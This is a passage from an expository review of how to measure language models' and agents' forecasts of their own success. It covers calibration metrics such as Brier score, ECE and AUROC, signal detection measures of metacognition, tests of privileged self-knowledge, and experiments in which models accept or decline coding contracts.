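Suppose the model had stated 10.3% for all 87 problems. Every estimate then falls in one band, where the mean estimate and the success rate are both 0.103. Overconfidence, ECE and reliability are all zero, so calibration is perfect. Resolution is also zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.093, little more than a quarter of the model's actual score. But every comparison between a success and a failure is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. These estimates would not help a mathematician decide which conjecture to try first. The model's actual estimates would be more useful for that, even though they are far too high.

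Nobody knew in August that the base rate would be 10.3%. On a standard benchmark, though, a model's accuracy is often known in advance, and stating that figure as the confidence for every question is an easy way to get a good calibration score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this can push the ECE towards zero.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of confidence on 842 questions. Models answered 28% of them correctly. Stated confidence had a low ECE, mostly because it stayed close to that base rate, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Agreement among ten sampled answers had twice the resolution and the lowest Brier score, even though it was not the best calibrated.

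The base rate also affects comparisons between test sets. A constant forecast equal to the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.093 when 10.3% of tasks succeed and 0.25 when half do, so a score of 0.15 would be poor on the first set and fairly good on the second. One way to adjust for this is the Brier skill score, which divides the model's score by the constant forecast's score and subtracts the result from 1. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the constant one, and about −2.8 for the conjectures.

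The raw score can be particularly misleading when accuracy is very low. If a model gets nearly every question wrong in some language, it gets a good Brier score by giving uniformly low confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, therefore advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

### Why the Brier score encourages honest estimates

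A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is q but states p. Its expected Brier score on that task is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Any estimate above or below q makes the expected score worse, so the Brier score is proper.

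Some other scores reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. One is the absolute difference |p − y|, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). For q = 0.6 this is 0.6 − 0.2p. Lower scores are better, and this one falls as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 60% would do best to state 100%.

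The logarithmic score is also proper:

Log score = −(1/N) · Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The slope of the expected log score is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is again at p = q. The model's log score on the conjectures, calculated from the band averages, is about 0.91. Always stating 0.5 would give 0.69, and always stating 0.103 would give 0.33.

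The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. The penalty for a failure after an estimate of 0.9 is 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.30 on the log score. After an estimate of 0.99, the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and after an estimate of 1, they are 1 and infinity. GPT-4 gave 100% to every answer in Xiong and colleagues' school mathematics test and got 6.4% wrong, so it would have an excellent Brier score of 0.064 but an infinite log score. The log score is probably the better choice if a confident mistake could be disastrous. For models that often answer "100%", testers usually have to cap the estimates just below 1, and the result then depends on the cap. Both scores can also be used as training rewards, since a model can't improve its expected reward by misstating its confidence.

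### Risk–coverage curves

A user may rely on the model only when its estimate is above some threshold and leave the other tasks to a person. Coverage is the share of tasks above the threshold, and risk is the failure rate among them. A risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage.

| Lowest estimate accepted | Problems | Solved | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
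| 0.80 | 9 | 3 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 17 | 4 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 26 | 6 | 30% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 45 | 7 | 52% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 87 | 9 | 100% | 90% |

Apart from the single problem at the top, risk falls as the threshold rises, as it should if the estimates discriminate. But it is at least 67% at every threshold in the table, so none would suit a user who can tolerate a failure rate of only 20%. Unlike the AUROC, the curve reflects both how well the model ranks tasks and how often it succeeds at them. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore have very different curves if one is much better at the task.

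### Bins, sample size and confidence intervals

The ECE depends on how the tester draws the bands, usually called bins. Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, while others put the same number of estimates in each. Wide bins can hide errors. If a model is overconfident by 10 points on half of the tasks in a bin and underconfident by 10 points on the other half, the errors cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

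The problem is worse with stated confidence, because models use so few different numbers. GPT-5.2's estimates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, are mostly 90, 95 and 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that switching from 10 bins to 20 changed the model's ECE by up to about 13%, since moving a boundary slightly can shift many answers into another bin. Michael and colleagues put estimates of exactly 1.0 in a separate bin to avoid mixing claims of certainty with estimates of 0.95.

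These choices don't always affect the conclusion. *Beyond the Final Layer* tried five bin counts between 5 and 25, and its models were better calibrated in English than in other languages every time. Some methods also reduce the tester's discretion. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which increases the number of bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) supplements its ten-bin ECE with a smoothed version that has no bin boundaries.

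Another problem is that small samples inflate the ECE. The ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a score above zero. If such a model's estimates for 100 tasks are spread evenly across ten bins, each bin has only ten outcomes, and chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 tasks, the average is about 0.03. An ECE of 0.08 on 100 tasks is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and comparing ECEs from samples of different sizes can be misleading.

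The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is even more sensitive to chance. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, suggests it for uses where one large error matters more than the average. For the conjectures it is 0.900, which comes entirely from the one problem in the top bin.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. For a success rate r measured on n tasks, the 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is:

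[r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 successes in 87, the interval runs from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even the upper end is far below the mean estimate of 61.7%, so chance can't plausibly explain the overconfidence. Three of the eight estimates between 0.80 and 0.89 were followed by success, which gives an interval of 14% to 69%. An estimate of 0.8 from this model could therefore mean a fairly good chance of success or quite a poor one.

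Testers often use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for an ECE, Brier score or AUROC. They draw a sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) resamples its questions this way.

The simple bootstrap treats every task as independent, but some of the conjectures are related. Khaitan and colleagues therefore sorted 92 of them, including the five with faulty statements, into 66 groups of related problems and resampled whole groups. The AUROC on this set was 0.718, with an interval from 0.407 to 0.906. The interval includes 0.5, so the model's estimates may not have distinguished the problems it solved from those it didn't. Nearly all the evidence comes from the little-known conjectures, where the model solved 8 of 46.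 It solved only one of the 46 better-known ones, to which it had given the lowest estimate allowed. The study gives strong evidence that the model was overconfident, but only weak evidence that it could rank the problems by how likely it was to solve them.

### What HELM measured

Morris and colleagues took the term calibration from the benchmark *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). HELM measures calibration with an ECE, calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. If a model gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its answer is the first option and its confidence is 0.6. HELM sorts the answers by confidence into ten bins with equal numbers of answers, then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

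HELM also reports two measures of selective classification, where a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. One is accuracy on the 10% of questions with the highest confidence. The other is accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, which summarises a risk–coverage curve with accuracy in place of risk. HELM includes these measures because many models give lower confidence to harder questions even when their probabilities are wrong. For the conjectures, the nearest equivalent to the first measure is the 33% success rate on the nine highest-rated problems.

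More accurate models were not always better calibrated. They were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

HELM's measure only partly matches Morris and colleagues' definition, which also covers forecasts and whole tasks. HELM's probabilities are a by-product of choosing an answer, so they can't show how well a model predicts its performance before an attempt. They are closer to after-the-fact judgements because they concern a particular answer, but the model doesn't review that answer to produce them. They also don't extend naturally to long tasks. A coding agent that has spent three hours on a bug has produced thousands of token probabilities, but none of them is its estimate of the chance that it fixed the bug. A model could therefore score very well on HELM's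 measure and still judge poorly which tasks it can finish.

HELM no longer fills even this narrower role for new models. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a shorter successor, dropped calibration because probabilities weren't available for many newer models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations in June 2026. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at developers' public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. Hidden probabilities are no longer much of an obstacle to measuring calibration, since testers can ask almost any model to state its confidence.

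### Choosing a measure

The table matches the measures to questions that a programmer might have about a coding agent.

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many of these 50 jobs will succeed? | Overconfidence |
| Does an estimate of 80% mean an 80% chance? | Reliability diagram, with an interval for each bin; ECE as a summary |
| Which five jobs should the agent try first? | AUROC, or the success rate among the highest-rated jobs |
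| How many jobs can run unsupervised if at most one in ten may fail? | Risk–coverage curve |
| Which of two agents gives better probabilities for the same jobs? | Brier score, or log score if confident mistakes are very costly |

The Brier score measures the quality of an agent's estimates, so the agent with the better score may be worse at fixing bugs. If two agents attempt the same jobs but succeed on different ones, their Brier scores aren't strictly comparable because each agent has its own base rate, though the skill score helps with this. AUROC can also vary with how good an agent is at the task, so psychologists developed measures such as meta-d′ that adjust for ability.

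A programmer with a record of past jobs can often still use a badly calibrated agent's estimates. If jobs rated 0.8 have succeeded 40% of the time over several hundred attempts, the programmer can read 0.8 as 40%, provided the agent and the kind of work stay the same. Eight past jobs, the number in the conjecture study's 0.80–0.89 band, are too few to make this correction.

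## Telling self-knowledge apart from knowing which tasks are hard

An agent can get a good AUROC without knowing anything about itself. Long bug reports often describe hard bugs, so an agent that gives lower estimates to longer reports will probably rank its jobs better than chance. A script that counts words would do the same. This may be good enough for the programmer's overnight decision. But every agent that follows the same rule gives the same estimates, so they can't reveal a weakness that only one agent has or help the programmer choose between two agents for a job.

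### Ability and signal detection theory

People usually judge their own answers better on an easy task than on a hard one, even if their insight into their own thinking is the same. Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a model has to say whether somebody has deleted a "the" from a sentence. Each sentence gives the model some evidence of a deletion, but the evidence is noisy, so an awkward but intact sentence may produce more of it than a sentence with a missing word. The theory treats the evidence as a number drawn from one of two bell curves of equal width, one for intact sentences and one, centered on a higher value, for sentences with a missing word. The model answers "deleted" when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

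The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the model can do the task. A tester calculates it from the hit rate H, the share of deletions the model reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of intact sentences it wrongly reports:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. If the model becomes more biased toward answering "deleted", both rates rise, but d′ stays the same.

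Confidence draws on the same evidence. Evidence far from the criterion leaves little doubt, while evidence close to it could easily have come from either kind of sentence. An ideal observer would therefore be more confident the farther the evidence is from the criterion. With the criterion midway between the curves, its confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if d′ is 2, but only about 0.66 if d′ is 1. Both observers judge their answers as well as their evidence allows, so the AUROCs differ only because one observer has better evidence.

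Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a model gave. Dividing meta-d′ by the model's real d′ gives its metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when the model uses all the available evidence. The table compares two invented models, each tested on equal numbers of intact and altered sentences.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 84% |
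| False-alarm rate | 31% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| meta-d′ | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| meta-d′ / d′ | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Model B has the higher AUROC, but only because it is better at the task. Model A makes better use of the evidence it has. A user would probably still prefer B, since it is right more often and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

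In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave the missing-word task and two other two-choice tasks to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. All the ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but the experiment couldn't establish that its ratio was higher by an amount that matters in practice. The models had similar d′ when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, so ability can't explain why DeepSeek's ratio on that task was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's. The ratio is an imperfect correction, however, and Servajean and Servajean cite recent research that questions whether it is fully independent of d′ and of a person's general tendency to be confident.

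### Open-ended questions and a withdrawn finding

Meta-d′ needs a task with two alternatives, because hits and false alarms are only defined for such tasks. A model that answers "Who painted this?" with a name isn't choosing between two options. Treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives and the model's confidence as its response doesn't solve the problem, because d′ and meta-d′ would then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio would be close to 1 whatever the model knew.

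Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains this problem, which affected an earlier version of the same study. First released in March 2026, the study asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 8,000 factual questions each, at seven settings of randomness. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. The revised version replaces the ratio with a measure from information theory:

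Normalised metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct, and I is the amount by which knowing the model's confidence reduces it. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, so H is 1 bit. If it is 80% accurate on the half where it is more confident and 20% accurate on the other half, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Knowing its confidence therefore removes 0.28 bits, for a score of 0.28. The score works for any kind of question and adjusts for the base rate. But it doesn't fully replace the ratio, because it compares the model's confidence with perfect knowledge of which answers are right rather than with the best use of the model's evidence.

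Cacioli also corrected the grader. The original program often rejected answers that gave the right name inside a longer sentence, which penalised models that wrote longer answers. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral 7B's accuracy on trivia rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, but its score for metacognitive information fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest.

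Earlier versions reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1 between the two. With the corrected grades, the correlation became −0.80 on trivia and zero on a second set of questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 could easily be due to chance. The scores on trivia still differ by a factor of two, from 0.151 for Gemma 2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3, but they rank the models in the same order as AUROC does. The scores may change again, since in a further check about 18% of the answers that the new grader rejected were correct.

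### Difficulty and the hard–easy effect

Overconfidence also depends on how hard the test is. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models. Across the question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but the gap varied widely from set to set. For instance, the models were overconfident on logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on school science.

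Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. LifeEval, the test in which models guess when a person will die, therefore uses one type of question and varies the person's sex, their current age and the margin of error allowed.

For each age i and sex, the life tables behind the true probabilities give q_i, the probability that somebody who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. For a person who has reached age a, the probability that a guess k is within r years is:

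P = Σ S_i · q_i, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

S_i = (1 − q_a)(1 − q_(a+1)) … (1 − q_(i−1))

S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. Suppose the risk of death is 6% at 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. If a person has reached 80, the chance that a guess of death at 81 is right to within a year is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, or about 20%. A model that gives its guess a 50% chance of being right is overconfident by 30 points, regardless of when the person actually dies. This scoring departs from the preregistered plan, which was to mark each guess as right or wrong.

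Difficulty is 1 minus the best possible guess's probability of success. The models were therefore very overconfident on the hardest questions, which had a one-year margin (34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%), and underconfident on the easiest, which had a 20-year margin.

The study included five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and six chat models.

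| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

If a model's confidence did not depend on difficulty at all, the figure in the last row would be about 1. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, scored 0.996. It was about as confident when it had to guess an age at death to within one year as when it had to guess to within 20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053.

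The reasoning and chat models were almost equally good at guessing, and the best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8%, so ability can't explain much of the difference in confidence. That difference may not come from reasoning alone, because several of the chat models were also smaller or older.

Regression to the mean can explain the hard–easy effect without any special bias about hard tasks. Michael and colleagues favour this explanation, in which confidence changes less than accuracy does because it is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering hard questions correctly and a 90% chance on easy ones. If it has poor information about difficulty, its best estimates might be 30% and 70%. It is then overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 on the easy ones, although its average confidence is exactly right on a test with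 equal numbers of each. If its estimates are pulled towards a fixed level such as 80%, a test with enough hard questions will also make it overconfident on average.

A tester can create a similar effect by accident. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and its estimate is always 50%, then its estimates are accurate. But if the tester labels the questions it failed as hard and the rest as easy, the model appears overconfident by 50 points on hard questions and underconfident by 50 on easy ones. LifeEval avoids this because its measure of difficulty comes from the life table, not the model's results. On ordinary tasks, a tester can use one set of attempts to measure difficulty and a separate set to score the estimates. A fair comparison of two agents' overconfidence also needs tasks on which they succeed about equally often.

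Good results on LifeEval, such as a correlation of 0.94, show that a model can recognise how hard a task is, but they aren't evidence of self-knowledge. The right confidence depends on when people die, which anyone can look up, and hardly at all on the model.

### Position in a long task

Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, which can also make agents that give an estimate at every step appear to have foresight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a study of training agents to forecast whether they will succeed, separates the possible explanations with four versions of AUROC. In each version, a step counts as a success if its attempt eventually succeeds.

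- Pooled AUROC compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one, whatever the task.
- Between-task AUROC first replaces each estimate with the average estimate for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages the results over tasks.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares only estimates from the same step number of the same task.

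Suppose two agents each try to fix an easy bug ten times and a hard bug ten times. Both fix the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Successful attempts take 10 steps, and failed attempts run to the 50-step limit. At every step, Agent A estimates its chance of success as 0.8 on the easy bug and 0.3 on the hard one. Agent B ignores which bug it is working on, starts every attempt with an estimate of 0.9 and lowers it slightly at each step.

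| Comparison | Agent A, which recognises the bug | Agent B, which counts steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Between-task | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Within-task | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For agent A, 90% of the steps in successful attempts come from the easy bug, and 90% of the steps in failed attempts come from the hard one. A random step from a successful attempt therefore has a higher estimate than a random step from a failed attempt 81% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90. But agent A can't tell which attempts at the same bug will succeed, so its within-task AUROC is at chance.

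Agent B gets its 0.90 because its estimates are lowest from step 11 onward, and only failed attempts last that long. At any given step, its estimate is the same in every attempt, so the depth-matched comparison is at chance. Using only first-step estimates would also put agent B at chance, because they are all tied. Agent A would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 there. Its estimates could help a programmer choose which bug to assign, but not decide whether to stop an attempt that is going badly.

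Real agents can do worse than agent B. Hathidara tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks before any training in forecasting. Its pooled AUROC over all steps was 0.740, while a rule that ranked earlier steps above later ones got 0.817. Over the first three steps, where that rule performs at chance, the agent's AUROC was 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 within them.

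The depth-matched figure over all steps was 0.633, with an interval from 0.565 to 0.715. The agent therefore seems to have had some idea of which attempts were going well, but it was much better at telling hard tasks from easy ones. The within-task figures are also less certain, because they can only use the 20 of 128 tasks that had both a success and a failure.

### Whether another model predicts the outcome equally well

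A model may predict its own mistakes by recognising the kind of question that AI models tend to get wrong. Another model could do that too, so testers compare how well the two models predict the first one's performance. If the first model predicts better when both have the same information about the task, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the other model can't get.

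In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this design, training one model to predict its own responses in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model predicted itself better, which they interpreted as evidence of privileged access. However, they tested predictions of behaviour, not of success, and a model could correctly predict that it will answer "Lyon" without knowing that the answer is wrong.

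The result could also arise because a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore applies a stricter test to 21 open models, in which a model has to predict itself better than a nearly identical model can predict it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes research that found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain. He concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

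Some newer evidence suggests that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, including for the Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning to draw on.

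The first step in testing whether a model can predict its own success is to measure how well the question alone predicts it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would get right. The classifier's only input was a summary of each question, produced by a text model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many of the answers. Its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the topic alone predicts many of its errors. The format also helps, since a yes-or-no question is easier to guess.

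Seo and colleagues then made these shortcuts less useful by removing yes-or-no questions or by using different topics for training and testing. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, separating the topics reduced the small model's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.576 and that of a probe on Llama's own activations from 0.888 to 0.703. Llama's advantage grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so its activations probably contain some information about its own chances of answering correctly. But a larger outside model might detect patterns in the questions that the small one missed, which would shrink the gap.

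A model's choices, like its activations, can reflect how hard a question is rather than what the model knows about its own abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses a "Delegate Game" in which models choose whether to answer a question or delegate it. The game is designed to discourage them from relying on surface signs of difficulty. In a version where models could pass instead of delegating, their choices were more closely related to the questions' objective difficulty.

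In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions about itself with those of another model of similar size. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models were also given the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the correct answers.

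The tie in the first comparison is weak evidence about privileged access, because neither model did much better than a constant prediction. Llama got about 78% of these questions right, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate as either model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, avoided this problem by using AUROC. They trained probes to predict a model's success on a question from either its own activations or another model's. Across full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the three models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On those questions, any information in a model's activations about its own success also predicts the other model's success.

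They therefore looked at the questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On the factual questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting whether it would succeed. This advantage appeared for all three models on all three factual datasets, but not in mathematics. It grew in the later layers, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has found a particular fact in its memory. The size of the advantage is probably exaggerated, because one model's success on these questions always means the other's failure, so any information the other model's activations carry about its own success is misleading. The result also doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence has the same advantage, since the comparison used only activations.

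*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested the stated predictions of models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of its tests concern behaviour, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, but one concerns success rates in different academic subjects. Even when the models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their results at only 0.43. When they made the same prediction about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.40. The other models' average results predicted a model's results far better, with a correlation of 0.83.

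This doesn't show that the models lack self-knowledge, because the same subjects were hard for all of them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model. Even predictions that fully accounted for a model's own peculiarities could hardly have been better than predictions based on which subjects are hard for AI models in general. A test can detect self-knowledge only if models of similar overall ability succeed and fail on different tasks.

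## Predicting success before starting and deciding whether to start

An accurate forecast helps an agent decide whether to take a job, even if the agent has no self-knowledge in the strict sense and only recognises that jobs of this kind are hard for every model. Forecasts can still fail by being wrong or by having no effect on what the agent does, and Barkan and colleagues tested for both.

### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

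Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed each task to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked each model how likely it was to solve the task in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the task yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. Hidden reasoning was off throughout, so that no model could write the function before giving its prediction.

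Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information about which tasks they would solve. To test whether more capable models forecast better, Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up the ranking and AUROC appeared to rise. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either. However, the Claude models had more room to improve, and most still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

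Much of this could reflect knowledge of which tasks are hard for models in general. Leaving out GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, there were 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. These 464 tasks made up 41% of the set, and a correct forecast for one model on any of them would have been correct for all the others.

Developers have since replaced all the models in this experiment, so its rankings are out of date, but later studies still found overconfidence. It was very large in the August 2026 study of open conjectures. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models as embodied agents, reports that before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success.

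### When an attempt is worth making

Whether overconfidence does any harm depends on the stakes. Suppose an attempt gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, declining is worth nothing, and the chance of success is p. The expected profit is:

pG − (1 − p)L = p(G + L) − L

This is positive when p > L/(G + L), the same threshold as for a tester's bets. The threshold is 1/2 if a success gains $1 and a failure costs $1, and it rises to 4/5 if a failure costs $4 and the gain stays the same.

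| Chance of success | Expected profit, loss of $1 | Expected profit, loss of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −$0.20 | −$2.00 |
| 0.6 | $0.20 | −$1.00 |
| 0.8 | $0.60 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $0.80 | $0.50 |

An overconfident forecast leads to a bad decision only when the forecast and the true chance of success are on opposite sides of the threshold for accepting a task. For example, a model might forecast a 90% chance of success on tasks it solves 60% of the time. If a success earns $1 and a failure loses $1, the model is right to accept these tasks, although it earns an average of $0.20 per task instead of the $0.80 its forecast implies. If a failure loses $4, the forecast still implies an average gain of $0.50, so the model accepts the tasks and loses an average of $1.00 on each.

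For the programmer with the overnight job, G and L might be measured in hours of work. If a fixed bug saves three hours and a failed attempt takes one hour to clean up, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, so the job is worth trying even when the chance of success is fairly low. If the agent can damage a live database, L is much larger, and the forecast has to be high and trustworthy. The rule also assumes that the agent has no other useful work. If it could gain A from another job in the same time, the threshold becomes (L + A)/(G + L).

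### Nine contracts in a row

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine $1 contracts in a row, each for a BigCodeBench task. If the model accepted a contract, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed the tests. All earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could look back at its record before each decision.

They built the contracts from the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. A series of nine tasks, each solvable or not, has 2^9 = 512 possible patterns, and they used each pattern once. Half the tasks at every position were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. A model could learn from a run of failures only that it had been succeeding less often than it expected, not that the next task would be easy.

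A model that accepts every contract averages zero profit, because it earns $1 on the solvable half and loses $1 on the other half. Declining every contract also earns zero. A model with perfect foresight accepts only the solvable half, so it earns an average of $0.50 per contract offered, or $4.50 over a series. In general, a model that accepts a share s of the solvable contracts and a share f of the unsolvable ones earns an average of (s − f)/2 dollars per contract offered.

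The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned the most from their failures, and their profits rose greatly between the first contract and the ninth. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts, the rate perfect foresight would produce. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

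Discrimination improved only slightly in most models and got worse in several smaller ones. Sonnet 3.5 profited even though its discrimination didn't improve. To see how this can happen, suppose a model forecasts 0.9 for 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 0.7 for all the others. Its AUROC is 0.70, but with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it lowers every forecast by 0.25 after some failures, to 0.65 and 0.45, it accepts only the tasks in the higher group and earns (0.8 − 0.4)/2, or $0.20 per contract. Its AUROC is still 0.70, and it is still overconfident, with an average forecast of 0.57. The original forecasts already separated the tasks just as well, but this couldn't affect any decision while every forecast was above the threshold.

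The real models behaved similarly, except that their acceptance rates fell much more than their forecasts did. All of them kept forecasting an average success rate above 50%, even though they could not do half the tasks in their record. The prompt instructed them to treat a failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence, so a model without that instruction might learn less.

### Whether the choices fitted the forecasts

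Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models acted on the probabilities they stated. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time, then looked for the stated probability in each group that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

The position of the cut-off shows how the model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If a model has earned nothing so far and its cut-off is t, then:

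t · u(1) + (1 − t) · u(−1) = u(0)

Here u is the value the model places on its total profit. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives u(−1) = −1, so losing a dollar counts as much as gaining one. A cut-off of 0.7 gives u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. Repeating the calculation for each successive dollar gives the whole function. The function rose with profit for every model, as it should if more money is better than less, and every model was averse to risk.

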